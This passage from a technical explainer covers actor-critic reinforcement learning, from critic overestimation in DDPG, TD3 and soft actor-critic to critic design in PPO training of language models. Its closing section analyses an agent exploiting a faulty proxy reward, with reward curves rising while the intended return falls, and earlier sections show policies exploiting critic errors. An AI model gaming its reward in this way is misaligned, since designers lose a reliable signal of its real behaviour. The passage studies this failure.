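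TD learning does little to prevent this, because it penalises errors in the critic's values but not in its slope. Na and Lee (2026), in *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing*, illustrate the problem with a task that has one state, actions from −1 to 1, and a reward of 1 only in a narrow band around 0.5. The true value is flat on both sides of the band, so any slope there comes from the critic's approximation. The critic they trained had irregular bumps rather than a smooth hill that could usefully lead the policy to the band. Their remedy averages the critic's targets over nearby actions and estimates the slope from values instead of differentiating the critic. It did better in most tasks with stepped rewards and about as well in tasks with smooth ones, but it introduces a bias that depends on the amount of averaging. *Distributional value gradients for stochastic environments*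 (2026) instead includes the slope in the critic's training objective.

*Continuous Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues, 2015) introduced deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), the best-known algorithm of this type. One cycle runs as follows.

1. The actor outputs an action, and the program adds random noise so that the agent tries alternatives.
2. The program stores the state, action, reward and next state in a replay buffer, a large memory of past experience, and draws a random batch from it.
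3. The critic moves toward the target r + γQ̂′(s′, μ′(s′)). Q̂′ and μ′ are target networks, copies of the critic and actor that change slowly.
4. The actor moves along the critic's slope at the stored states, using the actions it would choose now.
5. Each target network moves a small fraction of the way toward the network it copies.

Only step 3 uses the reward, so the actor learns about it entirely through the critic. DDPG learned more than 20 simulated control tasks with the same settings. Lillicrap and colleagues compared the trained critic's estimates with the returns in test episodes. The estimates were accurate in simple tasks and less accurate in harder ones, although the policies could still be good.

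### Why the best-looking action is overrated

Suppose ten actions have the same true value, and the critic's estimates of them have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Each estimate is correct on average, but the highest of the ten is too high by about 1.54 on average, because it is the one with the most positive error. The average excess is 0.56 with 2 actions, 2.51 with 100, and 3.24 with 1,000.

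Bootstrapping then carries the excess into other estimates. Q-learning, which builds its target from the largest estimate in the next state, passes the 1.54, discounted by γ, to the state before. If every state had ten such actions and fresh errors appeared at every update, the average overestimate b would settle where b = γ(b + 1.54), which is about 152 with γ = 0.99. Real critics should overestimate less, because a network's errors for similar actions are similar, which leaves fewer independent errors to choose among. DDPG's actor also follows the critic's slope instead of searching the whole range of actions, so it was less obvious that DDPG would have the same problem.

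Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, proved that it does under certain conditions. They compare two small steps of equal length from the same policy, one along the critic's gradient and one along the true gradient. The true gradient gives the larger gain in true value, and the critic's gradient gives the larger gain in estimated value. If the critic does not underrate the policy that the true step would reach, then on average

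Q̂(critic's step) ≥ Q̂(true step) ≥ Q(true step) ≥ Q(critic's step)

so the critic overrates the policy that training actually produces.

For example, suppose a robot has two motors and a current value of 10, which the critic estimates correctly. Each unit of the first motor's torque adds 1 to the true value, and the second motor has no effect. The critic is right about the first motor but wrongly estimates that the second also adds 1 per unit. A step of length 1 along the true gradient changes only the first motor's torque and raises both the true and estimated values to 11. A step of the same length along the critic's gradient increases both torques by 0.71, which raises the estimated value to 11.41 but the true value to only 10.71. If the critic had instead estimated that the second motor subtracts 1 per unit, the policy would have decreased that motor's torque, and the estimate would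 again have been 11.41. The critic therefore overestimates the value after the policy follows its gradient, whether its error about the second motor is positive or negative.

The condition on the critic matters because a critic that starts low enough can stay low. The proof also covers only one update. Fujimoto and colleagues argue that the errors can build up over many updates through a feedback loop. The critic overrates an action, the actor moves toward it, and the target r + γQ̂′(s′, μ′(s′)) passes the inflated estimate to earlier states. The actor then also moves toward actions that lead to s′.

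"Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods" tested whether the critic overestimates values in practice by training DDPG for a million steps on the simulated robots Hopper and Walker2d. It compared the critic's average estimate over 10,000 states with the average discounted return of 1,000 episodes run with the current policy from stored states. The estimates were clearly too high in both tasks.

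### Clipping, delay and smoothing

Fujimoto and colleagues made three changes to DDPG and called the result TD3, for twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient. The first is clipped double Q-learning. The agent trains two critics and uses the lower estimate in the target for both:

y = r + γ min(Q̂₁′(s′, a′), Q̂₂′(s′, a′))

The actor is trained to maximise only the first critic. In the ten-action example, the first critic overestimates the action it rates highest by 1.54 on average, while a second critic with independent errors has an average error of zero on that action. The smaller of the two estimates is only about 0.05 too low on average. In practice, the two critics learn from the same data and targets, so they share some errors, and taking the minimum cannot remove an error that both make.

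If an action was not chosen because a critic overestimated its value, the minimum of two independent critic estimates with standard deviation σ is too low by σ/√π on average, or 0.56 when σ is 1. If fresh errors of that size appeared at every update, bootstrapping could accumulate them into a bias of about −56 with γ = 0.99. *Hybrid TD3* (2026), which analyses agents that choose a discrete mode and continuous settings together, derives a bias that also scales with σ/√π. But it reports that this underestimation was more stable than the bias of the distributional methods in its comparison.

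Fujimoto and colleagues consider underestimation a much smaller problem than overestimation, because the policy avoids underrated actions and so does not spread their values to other states. But avoiding an action also prevents the agent from learning that it is good, as with the underrated right room in the earlier two-room example. Taking the minimum of the two critics lowers value estimates most where the critics disagree, which is often where the agent has little experience, so it makes updates safer but also narrows exploration.

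The second change is to update the actor and the target networks once for every two critic updates, so that the critic's error shrinks before the actor uses the critic. This gives the policy fewer chances to improve, and too long a delay would badly impair learning.

The third change, target smoothing, adds small random noise to the action in the target. Suppose the critic has a false peak 10 units high and 0.1 wide, centred on the action the policy chooses. With noise of standard deviation 0.2, only about 20% of the noisy actions fall on the peak, so the peak raises the average target by about 2 instead of 10. A true peak of the same width would shrink just as much, so smoothing undervalues actions that work only when they are precise.

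The table shows average returns over ten runs of a million steps each. The retuned DDPG has the same network and settings as TD3 but none of the three changes. Ant is a simulated four-legged robot.

| Version | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retuned DDPG | 8,401 | 1,062 | 2,362 | 564 |
| TD3 | 9,533 | 3,305 | 4,565 | 4,185 |
| TD3 without clipping | 9,793 | 1,837 | 2,579 | 850 |
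| TD3 without delay | 9,591 | 2,407 | 4,696 | 3,754 |
| TD3 without smoothing | 8,988 | 2,393 | 4,034 | 4,155 |

Clipping mattered most on Ant, where removing it reduced the return by 80%. It did not help on HalfCheetah, where adding it alone to the retuned DDPG lowered the return from 8,401 to 6,470. The right amount of pessimism therefore seems to depend on the task.

### Soft actor-critic and the entropy term

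Soft actor-critic, which Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) describe in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, also climbs the critic's slope but keeps the policy random. Its objective adds the policy's entropy H, a measure of how evenly it spreads its choices:

J = E[Σₜ (rₜ + αH(π(· | sₜ)))]

The temperature α sets how heavily the objective rewards randomness. The actor computes its action from the state and a random input, so the critic's gradient can still pass through the action to the actor's parameters. For a given critic and a single state, a policy that can take any form maximises the objective by choosing each action with probability proportional to exp(Q̂(s, a)/α).

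This limits how strongly the policy can react to one error. Suppose the critic overestimates the value of one of ten equally good actions by 1.54 and is right about the others. A policy that always picks the action with the highest estimate chooses the overestimated one every time. With α = 1, the soft policy chooses it 34% of the time, so the agent keeps collecting data on the alternatives. But the soft policy would still choose that action only 34% of the time if it really were better by 1.54. With α = 0.1, the policy picks it almost always, whether or not the difference is real.

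Haarnoja and colleagues found that a badly chosen temperature can drastically reduce performance, and that the right one varies between tasks and during training. Their version of soft actor-critic adjusts the temperature α automatically to keep the average entropy near a set level. It also uses the minimum of two critics, both in the targets and in the actor's update, so like TD3, it tends to underestimate values. In their tests, DDPG made no progress on Ant or Humanoid, while soft actor-critic learned both. A real four-legged robot trained with soft actor-critic learned to walk in about two hours.

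### How a critic's values can diverge

Besides being overestimated, a critic's values can grow without limit when training combines function approximation (states share parameters), bootstrapping and off-policy data. Sutton and Barto call this combination the deadly triad.

In a standard textbook example, the critic has only one parameter, w, and estimates state A at w and state B at 2w. A always leads to B, B ends the episode, and every reward is 0, so both true values are 0. w starts at 1, and the data contain only steps from A to B. With γ = 0.99, the TD error is 0.99 × 2w − w = 0.98w. With a learning rate of 0.1, each update multiplies w by 1.098, so after 50 updates it is about 107. w keeps growing because raising the estimate for A towards its target raises the target by nearly twice as much.

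Removing any one of the three ingredients stops the growth.

- With on-policy data, every visit to A is followed by a visit to B, where the target is 0. The update for B subtracts 0.4w, so the two updates together multiply w by about 0.70.
- With complete returns instead of bootstrapping, the target for A is 0, and each update multiplies w by 0.9.
- With a separate parameter for each state, raising A's estimate leaves B's unchanged. A's estimate approaches 0.99 times B's and stops there.

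Target networks slow the growth here but do not stop it. If the target network moves 0.5% of the way toward the current value at each update, as in TD3, w still grows, but by less than 0.5% per update. In practice, this slowing can be enough. Lillicrap and colleagues found that DDPG learned very poorly in many tasks without target networks, and they accepted that target networks also delay the spread of correct values.

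In deep actor-critic training, the actor can also make the critic's values diverge. Fujimoto and colleagues trained critics on the Hopper task with target networks that changed at different speeds. The values converged at every speed when the policy was fixed, but diverged with fast-changing targets when the policy also learned from the critic.

### Learning from a fixed dataset

An agent that keeps acting can correct its estimate of an overrated action by trying it, as in the two-room example. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent can't make this correction because it trains on a fixed dataset. Developers use this approach when collecting new experience would be expensive or dangerous.

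Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, call the resulting problem extrapolation error. The target for a stored step contains Q̂(s′, μ(s′)), and the network outputs this value even if the dataset has no example of the action μ(s′), or a similar one, in that state. Even where data exist, the few recorded outcomes may be unrepresentative, and the critic's training gives more weight to actions that are common in the dataset than to those the policy now prefers.

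*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* trained DDPG agents on Hopper using only data that other agents had collected. The first dataset came from a million steps by a DDPG agent with a lot of added noise. The second came from a DDPG agent that was learning at the same time, so both agents trained on identical data but only one of them chose the actions. The third came from an expert. In all three cases, the agent that could not act did much worse than the one that collected the data. With the second dataset, this gap appeared in every run. With the expert's data, the agent soon preferred actions that the expert had never taken, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn the task.

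One remedy is a behaviour constraint, which keeps the policy close to actions in the data. In batch-constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ), developed by Fujimoto and colleagues, a generative model proposes actions like those in the dataset, and the agent adjusts each one slightly and picks the one the critic rates highest. This amounts to imitation if there is one proposal and no adjustment, and becomes ordinary Q-learning, with all its extrapolation errors, if proposals and adjustments are unlimited. BCQ was the only method they tested that matched or beat the data-collecting policy on every task, though plain imitation did better with expert data. However, the constraint prevents the agent from discovering good actions that the dataset lacks.

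The same difficulty appeared in Atari games. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) trained several algorithms on data from a single policy. The existing algorithms did worse than that policy, and a version of BCQ for discrete actions did best.

A conservative critic leaves the policy free but lowers the estimates of unfamiliar actions. Conservative Q-learning, a method from 2020, adds a penalty to the critic's loss that lowers its estimates for actions the policy favours and raises them for actions in the data. If each action has its own estimate, minimising half the squared error plus this penalty gives

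Q̂(s, a) = target − β(π(a | s)/π_data(a | s) − 1)

where β is the strength of the penalty and π_data gives how often each action appears in the data. With β = 1, an action that the policy takes 90% of the time and the data contain 10% of the time has an estimate 8 below its target. An action with the opposite frequencies has an estimate 0.89 above it. The penalty depends only on frequency, so if the rare action is in fact excellent, the critic underrates it by the same 8, and a fixed dataset provides no new evidence to correct this.

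### Recent evidence on unsolved problems

The methods of 2018 to 2020 reduced these problems but did not solve them, and researchers still propose new forms of pessimism. *Stochastic Actor-Critic* (2026) attributes overestimation to uncertainty in the critic's targets and lowers the targets in proportion to an estimate of that uncertainty. *Collaborative Weighting with Pessimistic Critic for Mitigating Overestimation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives less weight to unreliable samples and draws cautious values from a predicted distribution of returns. It can be added to DDPG, TD3 or soft actor-critic. Both methods could suit tasks where taking the minimum of two critics is too pessimistic, but their uncertainty estimates are also learned and may be wrong for unfamiliar actions. For offline training, *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still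 describes overestimation as difficult to solve, because the learned policy inevitably selects actions that the data do not cover.

Newer kinds of policy, such as flow policies, can exploit a critic in the same way. A flow policy turns random noise into an action through a series of small steps, and developers can adjust those steps in the direction that raises the critic's score. *Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares several ways to compute this adjustment. The method whose actions received the highest critic scores also produced the actions furthest from the dataset, and the agent that used it performed poorly.

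A rising critic score is weak evidence that a policy has improved. In *FlowDPG* (2026), which trains flow policies for real robots, the critic rated the trained policy's actions above the human demonstrators'. The paper cautions that such scores cannot separate real gains from exploited errors, even when the policy has moved only slightly away from the demonstrations. It therefore also takes a policy trained only to imitate the demonstrations, not to maximise the critic, and tests whether actions that lean in the direction of the critic's gradient lead to more observed progress on the task. This avoids judging the critic by its own scores, but it checks the gradient only near actions that the imitating policy already takes.

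## Critics in the training of language models

When developers train a language model with PPO, the critic is usually a copy of the model with a new output layer that estimates, at each token, the score of the finished response. The response may end thousands of tokens later, and its score gives little information about any one token. If an 8,000-token answer is wrong, all 8,000 partial texts get the same target of 0, including those from before the first mistake. The same partial text also rarely appears twice, so the critic has to generalise from similar ones.

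A critic may have to solve the problem to estimate the value of a partial solution accurately. Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026) give the example of Sudoku in *Le Critique*. A half-filled grid is correct so far only if its entries match the complete solution, so a critic given only the grid has to work out much of the puzzle itself.

### How a poor critic shortened the answers

Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, traced a failure of PPO to its critic. The team, at ByteDance, trained Qwen2.5-32B to solve competition mathematics by writing out long reasoning before the answer. They began with two settings that were common in training on human preferences: λ = 0.95, and a critic copied from a reward model. As soon as training began, the responses became much shorter and the test scores fell. The verifier checked only the final answer and was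 unlikely to favour short responses, so the team examined the advantages. They give this explanation:

1. A reward model learns to score finished responses at their last token. It tends to give unfinished text a lower score, and the lowest scores fall near the beginning.
2. A critic copied from it therefore gives rising estimates along a response, even when the chance of success stays the same. Each rise produces a positive TD error.
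3. GAE adds up these errors. If the estimate rises by 0.001 per token, a token far from the end gains 0.001/(1 − 0.95) = 0.02 in advantage, while a token with ten rises ahead of it gains only 0.008.
4. Early tokens therefore get inflated advantages, and the policy learns to write shorter responses.

The last step needs more explanation, because inflation that is the same for every possible next token acts as a baseline and averages out. The GAE bias formula suggests a more specific cause: the critic underrates unfinished text but is not used to score finished responses. Suppose the model would be right 50% of the time if it answered now and 70% of the time if it kept reasoning, and the critic estimates 0.2 for any unfinished text. With one-step TD errors, answering now gets an average advantage estimate of 0.5 − 0.2 = +0.3, and continuing gets 0.2 − 0.2 = 0. The update therefore favours answering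 now, which is the worse choice, and responses get shorter.

Setting λ to 0.95 also slowed the correction of the error that the critic had inherited from the reward model. The final reward has a direct weight of about 0.006 in the advantage of a token 100 tokens earlier, and about 5 × 10⁻²³ at a distance of 1,000 tokens. The critic's training target uses the same weights, so far from the end, the critic was learning almost entirely from its own estimates.

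### Pretraining the critic and separating the two λ values

Yuan and colleagues made two changes and called the result value-calibrated PPO, or VC-PPO. In the first, value pretraining, they froze the policy, sampled responses from it, and trained the critic to predict the final scores before the policy started to learn. The critic's loss fell quickly at first, which they interpret as the critic finding the right range of values, and then slowly, as it learned which tokens help.

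They also used separate λ values for the critic and the actor. The critic's λ is 1, so its target is the final score however long the response is, while the actor's λ is below 1. They reason that noisy targets harm a regression less than noisy advantages harm a policy gradient, because the regression averages over many examples.

The paper's introduction reports that these changes raised accuracy on the AIME mathematics competition from 5.6% to 49.0%, but the PPO run was limited to 8,000 tokens and the best VC-PPO run to 16,000. The table compares runs with the same limit, scored on one attempt per problem.

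| Method | AIME, 8,000 tokens | AIME, 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 5.6 | – |
| GRPO | 35.8 | 38.9 |
| VC-PPO without separate λ values | 29.4 | – |
| VC-PPO | 41.9 | 48.8 |

In mathematics, VC-PPO scored 36 points higher than PPO and 6 to 10 points higher than GRPO at equal length. VC-PPO and GRPO were within a point of each other on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and on Codeforces programming problems.

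The row without separate λ values has the same AIME and GPQA scores as a run in which the actor and the critic both used λ = 1, so it probably does not show what happens when both use 0.95. It is better evidence that the actor benefits from some bootstrapping. With the critic's λ held at 1, the AIME score was 34.3 with an actor λ of 0.9, 41.3 with 0.95, 41.9 with 0.99 and 29.4 with 1.

The amount of pretraining also mattered. After 100 steps of policy training, the score was 20.6 with 50 steps of value pretraining, 30.1 with 100 and 25.1 with 150. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the longest pretraining overfitted the critic. They report only one score for each setting, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

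### Can any value function be used without adding bias?

To justify the separate λ values, Yuan and colleagues argue that inserting an arbitrary value function adds no bias to the policy gradient. With γ = 1 and a single reward R at the end, the advantage estimate for a token with D steps left, counting its own, is

Âₜ = (1 − λ)(V̂(sₜ₊₁) + λV̂(sₜ₊₂) + … + λ^(D−2)V̂(sₜ₊D₋₁)) + λ^(D−1)R − V̂(sₜ)

Their proof correctly removes the last term, −V̂(sₜ), because it is a baseline. But the critic's estimates of later states remain, and these depend on the token the model chose. With λ = 0.95 and 100 steps left, they account for 99.4% of the weight.

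For example, suppose token A leads to a 60% chance of a right answer and token B to a 40% chance, and the critic overrates the text after B by 0.3 for the next few hundred tokens. B then appears better than A by 0.1, although it is worse by 0.2. The paper's own results also contradict the general claim that any value function is harmless, because a critic copied from the reward model biased the policy toward short responses.

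Training the critic with a different λ from the actor's does not by itself bias the policy gradient. If the critic is exact, the gradient is unbiased however the critic was trained. If the critic is inexact, the gradient is guaranteed to be unbiased only when the actor uses λ = 1. Yuan and colleagues got their best scores with λ below 1, so the reduction in noise seems to have outweighed the bias in their runs.

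### VAPO and the length of the response

A fixed λ treats short and long responses differently, because the final reward fades with distance. Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, the ByteDance team's next method, make λ depend on the response's length l:

λ = 1 − 1/(αl), with α = 0.05

The weights on the TD errors then add up to about αl, which is a twentieth of the response's length in tokens. The value of λ is 0.8 for a response of 100 tokens, 0.95 for 400 and 0.998 for 10,000.

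This change is presented as a remedy for the fading reward, but with α = 0.05 the final reward's weight at the first token is still only about 2 × 10⁻⁹, regardless of response length. In a 10,000-token response, each token's advantage depends mainly on the next 500 tokens or so instead of the next 20. Tokens near the end therefore get more of the real reward, but early tokens still depend on the critic.

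VAPO combines this rule with value pretraining, separate λ values and four changes that do not involve the critic. It scored 60 on AIME 2024 with Qwen2.5-32B, averaged over 32 attempts per problem, compared with 5 for PPO and 50 for DAPO, which has no critic. Three repeated runs all peaked between 60 and 61. The score fell to 11 without value pretraining, to 33 without separate λ values, and to 45 with a fixed λ. Removing any one of the other four changes lowered it by 5 to 14 points.

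Those seven losses add up to 123 points, more than twice the 55-point gap between VAPO and PPO, so the changes depend heavily on one another. The 10-point lead over DAPO does not isolate the effect of a critic, because VAPO also trains the model to imitate its own correct answers. All of these scores come from ByteDance's own tests.

### Checking the critic against sampled continuations

*VinePPO* (2024) measured the accuracy of a critic directly, which AIME scores do not do. A language model can restart from any partial text, so the program samples several continuations of a partial solution and averages their scores. This average is an unbiased estimate of the partial solution's true value, but it is noisy when the outcome is uncertain. With nine continuations, the standard error is 0.17 if the true value is 0.5, and zero if every continuation must succeed or every one must fail.

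In the paper's tests on reasoning problems, PPO's critic often rated hopeless partial solutions as good and promising ones as bad. Its accuracy started low and rose to about 65%, while the sampled estimates were 70% to 90% accurate throughout training. For most of training, the critic did little better than chance at picking the best of several next steps. With λ = 1, the critic's errors add only noise, but with a lower λ they can push the policy toward the wrong step.

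The sampled estimates became more accurate as a solution progressed, while the critic's estimates became less accurate. *VinePPO* suggests that the critic can rely on memory for early steps because they resemble the training data, but that later steps are too varied for this to work.

VinePPO replaces the critic with these sampled estimates. This avoids the critic's bias but requires generating much more text. A solution with 20 steps and nine continuations per step needs 180 extra continuations. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) notes that the amount of extra text grows with the length of the response, and therefore uses learned critics instead. It tests separately whether they distinguish good responses from bad ones and whether they follow changes in value within a single response.

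A high explained variance mainly shows the first ability. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026), which trains models to use tools, divides each response into segments and uses the change in the critic's estimate across a segment as its advantage. On attempts held out from training, the critic's explained variance reached 0.76 for a 3-billion-parameter model and 0.79 for a larger one. The paper argues that a higher explained variance makes the sign of each change more reliable. This is probably true on average, but in the earlier example with two buildings, a critic with an explained variance of 0.96 ranked the rooms wrongly in both.

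### Giving the critic information that the policy lacks

Because developers discard the critic after training, it can use information that the policy will never have, such as the reference answer to a math problem. Venkatraman and colleagues, at Mistral AI and the research institute Mila, call this kind of critic a privileged value function.

The gradient stays unbiased under two conditions. First, the hidden information must be independent of the next token, given the text so far. The usual baseline proof then applies, because the score still averages to zero with the hidden information held fixed. Second, the actor must use λ = 1 unless the critic is exact.

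A reference answer meets the first condition because it exists before the model writes anything. Other responses to the same prompt, and their scores, also meet it because the model samples them independently. The response's own later tokens, its final score and any feedback on it do not meet it. A critic that received the final score could predict it perfectly and reach an explained variance of 1, but every advantage would then be zero, so the policy would learn nothing.

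A reference answer makes the value of a partial solution easier for the critic to estimate. It doesn't change the true value, because the problem already determines the answer. For example, a critic given the solved Sudoku grid can compare entries instead of solving the puzzle.

Venkatraman and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-4B-Instruct and λ = 1 throughout, so the critic served only as a baseline. The tasks and the information they gave the critic were:

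- **Reasoning Gym**, a mixture of generated puzzles: the correct answer.
- **CodeIO**, predicting a program's inputs or outputs: three other responses to the same prompt, with their scores.
- **Sudoku**, one cell per turn: the solved grid.

The privileged critic led to a higher training reward than an ordinary critic in every setting, and a higher one than the group mean in every setting where both were tested. The gain over the ordinary critic was largest on Sudoku and smallest on Reasoning Gym with groups of eight. On CodeIO, the ordinary critic did slightly worse than the group mean.

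These results come from two or three runs per setting and measure reward during training, not performance on new problems. The comparison with the group mean holds the number of responses equal, but not the amount of computing. On Reasoning Gym, training with a critic required four eight-GPU machines instead of two. The comparison between the two critics is fairer because both used the same hardware.

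In *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on only 1,460 mathematics problems. Giving the critic the reference answers made training reward rise faster, but accuracy on new problems from AIME 2025 peaked earlier and then declined. With about 40,000 training problems, the reference answers improved both training reward and AIME accuracy. A policy can overfit its training problems even when the gradient is unbiased, because the gradient is unbiased only for those problems.

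In another of their tests, a language model graded open-ended answers against a written rubric. Giving the critic the rubric raised its explained variance but did not improve the policy. Venkatraman's and Qi's groups both found that hidden information helps the critic predict, but the benefit to the policy varied with the task.

### A recipe for a stable critic

Qi and colleagues used their small dataset to find out which parts of critic-based training cause instability. The starting model could already solve every problem, so a sound method should reach a training reward of nearly 100%. PPO's reward rose and then collapsed, even with λ = 1. Training became stable when they used DPPO, a variant of PPO that limits the absolute change in each token's probability instead of the ratio. Lowering λ to 0.99 made training unstable again, so they used this setting to test the critic, making several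 changes in turn.

1. **Keep values in range.** Rewards were 0 or 1, but the critic's output layer could produce any number. They passed its output z through the function 1/2 + arctan(z)/π, which lies between 0 and 1. This removed the extreme estimates and stabilised training.
2. **Train the critic on final scores.** With λ = 0.99 in its target, the critic's explained variance rose almost to 1 while policy training remained unstable, because the critic was predicting a target made largely of its own estimates. With λ = 1 in the target, training became more stable and faster.
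3. **Leave the advantages unscaled.** Many PPO programs subtract the batch's mean advantage and divide by its standard deviation. When a policy is nearly perfect, the advantages may all lie within 0.02 of zero. Dividing them by a standard deviation of 0.01 turns this residual noise into numbers as large as 2. Subtracting the mean can also reverse a sign. In a batch with advantages of +0.1 and +0.5, the smaller one becomes −0.2.
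4. **Adapt λ to the response's length.** They used VAPO's formula with α = 0.4. A fixed λ of 0.99 learned the training problems fastest, but its accuracy on AIME 2025 fell after an early peak. λ = 1 avoided the fall but learned more slowly, and the adaptive rule gave the best compromise.

The value of α changes the method considerably, as the table shows for an 8,000-token response. The third column gives the distance at which a TD error's weight has fallen to about 37%.

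| Setting | λ | Distance in tokens | Weight of final reward at first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed λ, as in common PPO practice | 0.95 | 20 | 10⁻¹⁷⁸ |
| VAPO, α = 0.05 | 0.9975 | 400 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Qi and colleagues, α = 0.4 | 0.9997 | 3,200 | 0.08 |
| Venkatraman and colleagues, additional test | 0.999888 | 8,900 | 0.41 |
| No bootstrapping | 1 | No limit | 1 |

In that additional test, on Reasoning Gym, lowering λ from 1 to 0.999888 clearly raised the reward with both ordinary and privileged critics. Venkatraman and colleagues point out that studies comparing only λ = 0.95 and λ = 1, as DeepSeek's did for its R1 model, can miss the narrow range just below 1. A poor result at 0.95 is therefore weak evidence about whether a small amount of bootstrapping would help.

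Qi and colleagues also compared their recipe with Dr. GRPO at larger scale, using the same total number of responses but one per prompt instead of 16. Their method did better with the 1.5-billion-parameter model on 40,000 problems and with Qwen3-30B-A3B on another mathematics set. It did about equally well with the base version of Qwen3-30B-A3B. On the rubric task it learned faster, but Dr. GRPO eventually caught up. Matching the number of responses does not account for the computing and memory that the critic requires.

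These experiments also give an outside test of ByteDance's methods, because the critic-based baseline used separate λ values and a length-adaptive λ. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, that baseline stopped improving on AIME 2025 after the first 100 steps. This suggests that ByteDance's corrections to λ are not enough on their own. It does not refute VAPO, because the baseline had only 15 iterations of critic pretraining and lacked some of VAPO's other changes. So far, the evidence that bounded values and unscaled advantages outperform that baseline comes only from Qi and colleagues' own tests.

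Asymmetric PPO, a 2026 method that Wei and colleagues cite, uses "mini-critics" instead of a critic as large as the policy.

### Choosing between the critic and the group mean

A critic is often least accurate early in training, when a group mean may be the better baseline. For each group of responses, *EVPO* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the critic as the baseline if the critic's explained variance is above zero, and the group mean otherwise. The actor uses λ = 1 in both cases.

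The threshold follows from splitting up the variance. Let P be the variance of the true values across states, E the variance of the critic's errors, and N the variance that chance adds to the outcomes. Returns have a variance of P + N. After subtracting the critic's estimates, a variance of E + N remains, provided the critic's errors are independent of that chance. The explained variance is therefore

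EV = 1 − (E + N)/(P + N) = (P − E)/(P + N)

A critic's explained variance is positive exactly when its errors vary less than the true values do. If the true values have variance P = 0.16, the noise in the returns has variance N = 0.09, and the critic's errors have variance E = 0.20, the explained variance is (P − E)/(P + N) = −0.16. Subtracting a constant from the returns would then leave less noise than subtracting the critic's estimates.

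Pan and colleagues also deliberately varied the critic's quality. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, the critic's explained variance stayed low for about the first 150 steps of PPO training. Learning sped up when they either used the group mean for the first 50 steps or trained the critic alone for 200 steps beforehand. In FrozenLake, a grid game with random slips, performance fell as they added more noise to a trained critic. These results support ByteDance's case for pretraining the critic, although Qi and colleagues saw no benefit from it on their small dataset.

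The table gives the best validation success rates, in percent. The games and WebShop, a simulated shopping site, used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and mathematics used the 7B version. StarPO-S is another method that uses a critic.

| Method | Sokoban | FrozenLake | WebShop | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31.4 | 61.1 | 25.2 | 37.3 |
| StarPO-S | 45.5 | 35.9 | 17.8 | 37.1 |
| GRPO | 15.6 | 23.4 | 14.3 | 37.9 |
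| DAPO | 16.2 | 20.7 | 12.7 | 38.5 |
| EVPO | 60.4 | 68.4 | 30.3 | 41.6 |

EVPO led on every task, by 15 points on Sokoban but only 3 on mathematics. Each score is the highest reached during a training run, measured over 16 attempts at each of 32 problems. Even if all 512 attempts were independent, a score near 40% would have a standard error of about 2 points, so the lead on mathematics could be partly chance. The evidence here includes no tests of EVPO by other groups.

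Pan and colleagues prove that their rule never gives noisier advantages than the better of the two baselines. The proof uses exact variances, but the program estimates them from a small group of responses. The program also uses the same scores to choose the baseline and to compute advantages against it. One response's score can change which baseline is chosen, so the baseline depends partly on that response's actions, which can bias the gradient.

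Venkatraman and colleagues avoid this in TETHER, which mixes the two baselines instead of switching between them:

b = (1 − ρ) × leave-one-out mean + ρ × critic's estimate

For each batch, the program fits ρ to predict the final scores, using only earlier batches. ρ starts at 0 and rises as the critic improves. A mixture can be more accurate than either baseline if their errors differ. Suppose the errors are independent, with a variance of 0.01 for the group mean and 0.04 for the critic. The best ρ is then 0.2, and the mixture's error has a variance of 0.64 × 0.01 + 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.008.

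In tests with 4-billion-parameter models, TETHER earned more reward than an ordinary critic on all four tasks. It beat the group mean on Reasoning Gym and on MiniF2F, a set of formal mathematics problems, and matched it on CodeIO. It did worse than the group mean on Sudoku, although ρ settled at its highest value there. Venkatraman and colleagues suspect that when the critic is poor early in training, the policy cannot make up for the slow start even if the critic later predicts well. TETHER's results, like EVPO's, come only from its developers.

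## When the reward is a proxy for the intended goal

In the two-room example, the reward was correct and the critic overrated the left room. Now suppose the critic is accurate and the reward is wrong. The designers still value the left room at 4 and the right room at 5, but the program pays 2 extra in the left room, so the agent receives 6 there on average. An accurate critic then estimates the rooms at 6 and 5. With γ = 0.9, going left is worth 5.4 and going right is worth 4.5. Under a policy that picks each half the time, the starting state is worth 4.95, so the advantages are +0.45 for left and −0.45 for right. The expected gradient on the left logit is

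0.5 × 0.45 × 0.5 + 0.5 × (−0.45) × (−0.5) = +0.225

The faulty critic produced the same wrong gradient, but experience corrected it. Experience does not correct the gradient when the reward is faulty, because each visit to the left room gives a reward of about 6, as the critic predicted.

| Expected gradient on left logit | Wrong critic, correct reward | Accurate critic, wrong reward |
|---|---|---|
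| λ = 0 | +0.225 | +0.225 |
| λ = 0.95 | −0.2025 | +0.225 |
| λ = 1 | −0.225 | +0.225 |
| Any λ, once the critic has learned the average rewards | −0.225 | +0.225 |

If training continues until the agent always goes left, the measured return rises from 4.95 to 5.4, while the return the designers care about falls from 4.05 to 3.6. The reward curve and the critic's accuracy both look good throughout, so only a separate check of the agent's behaviour can reveal the problem.

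### Splitting the advantage into two parts

Any proxy reward equals the intended reward plus a gap. Here the gap is 2 in the left room and 0 elsewhere. For a fixed policy, Q^π and V^π are expected sums of rewards, so they split in the same way, and so does the difference between them:

A_proxy = A_intended + A_gap

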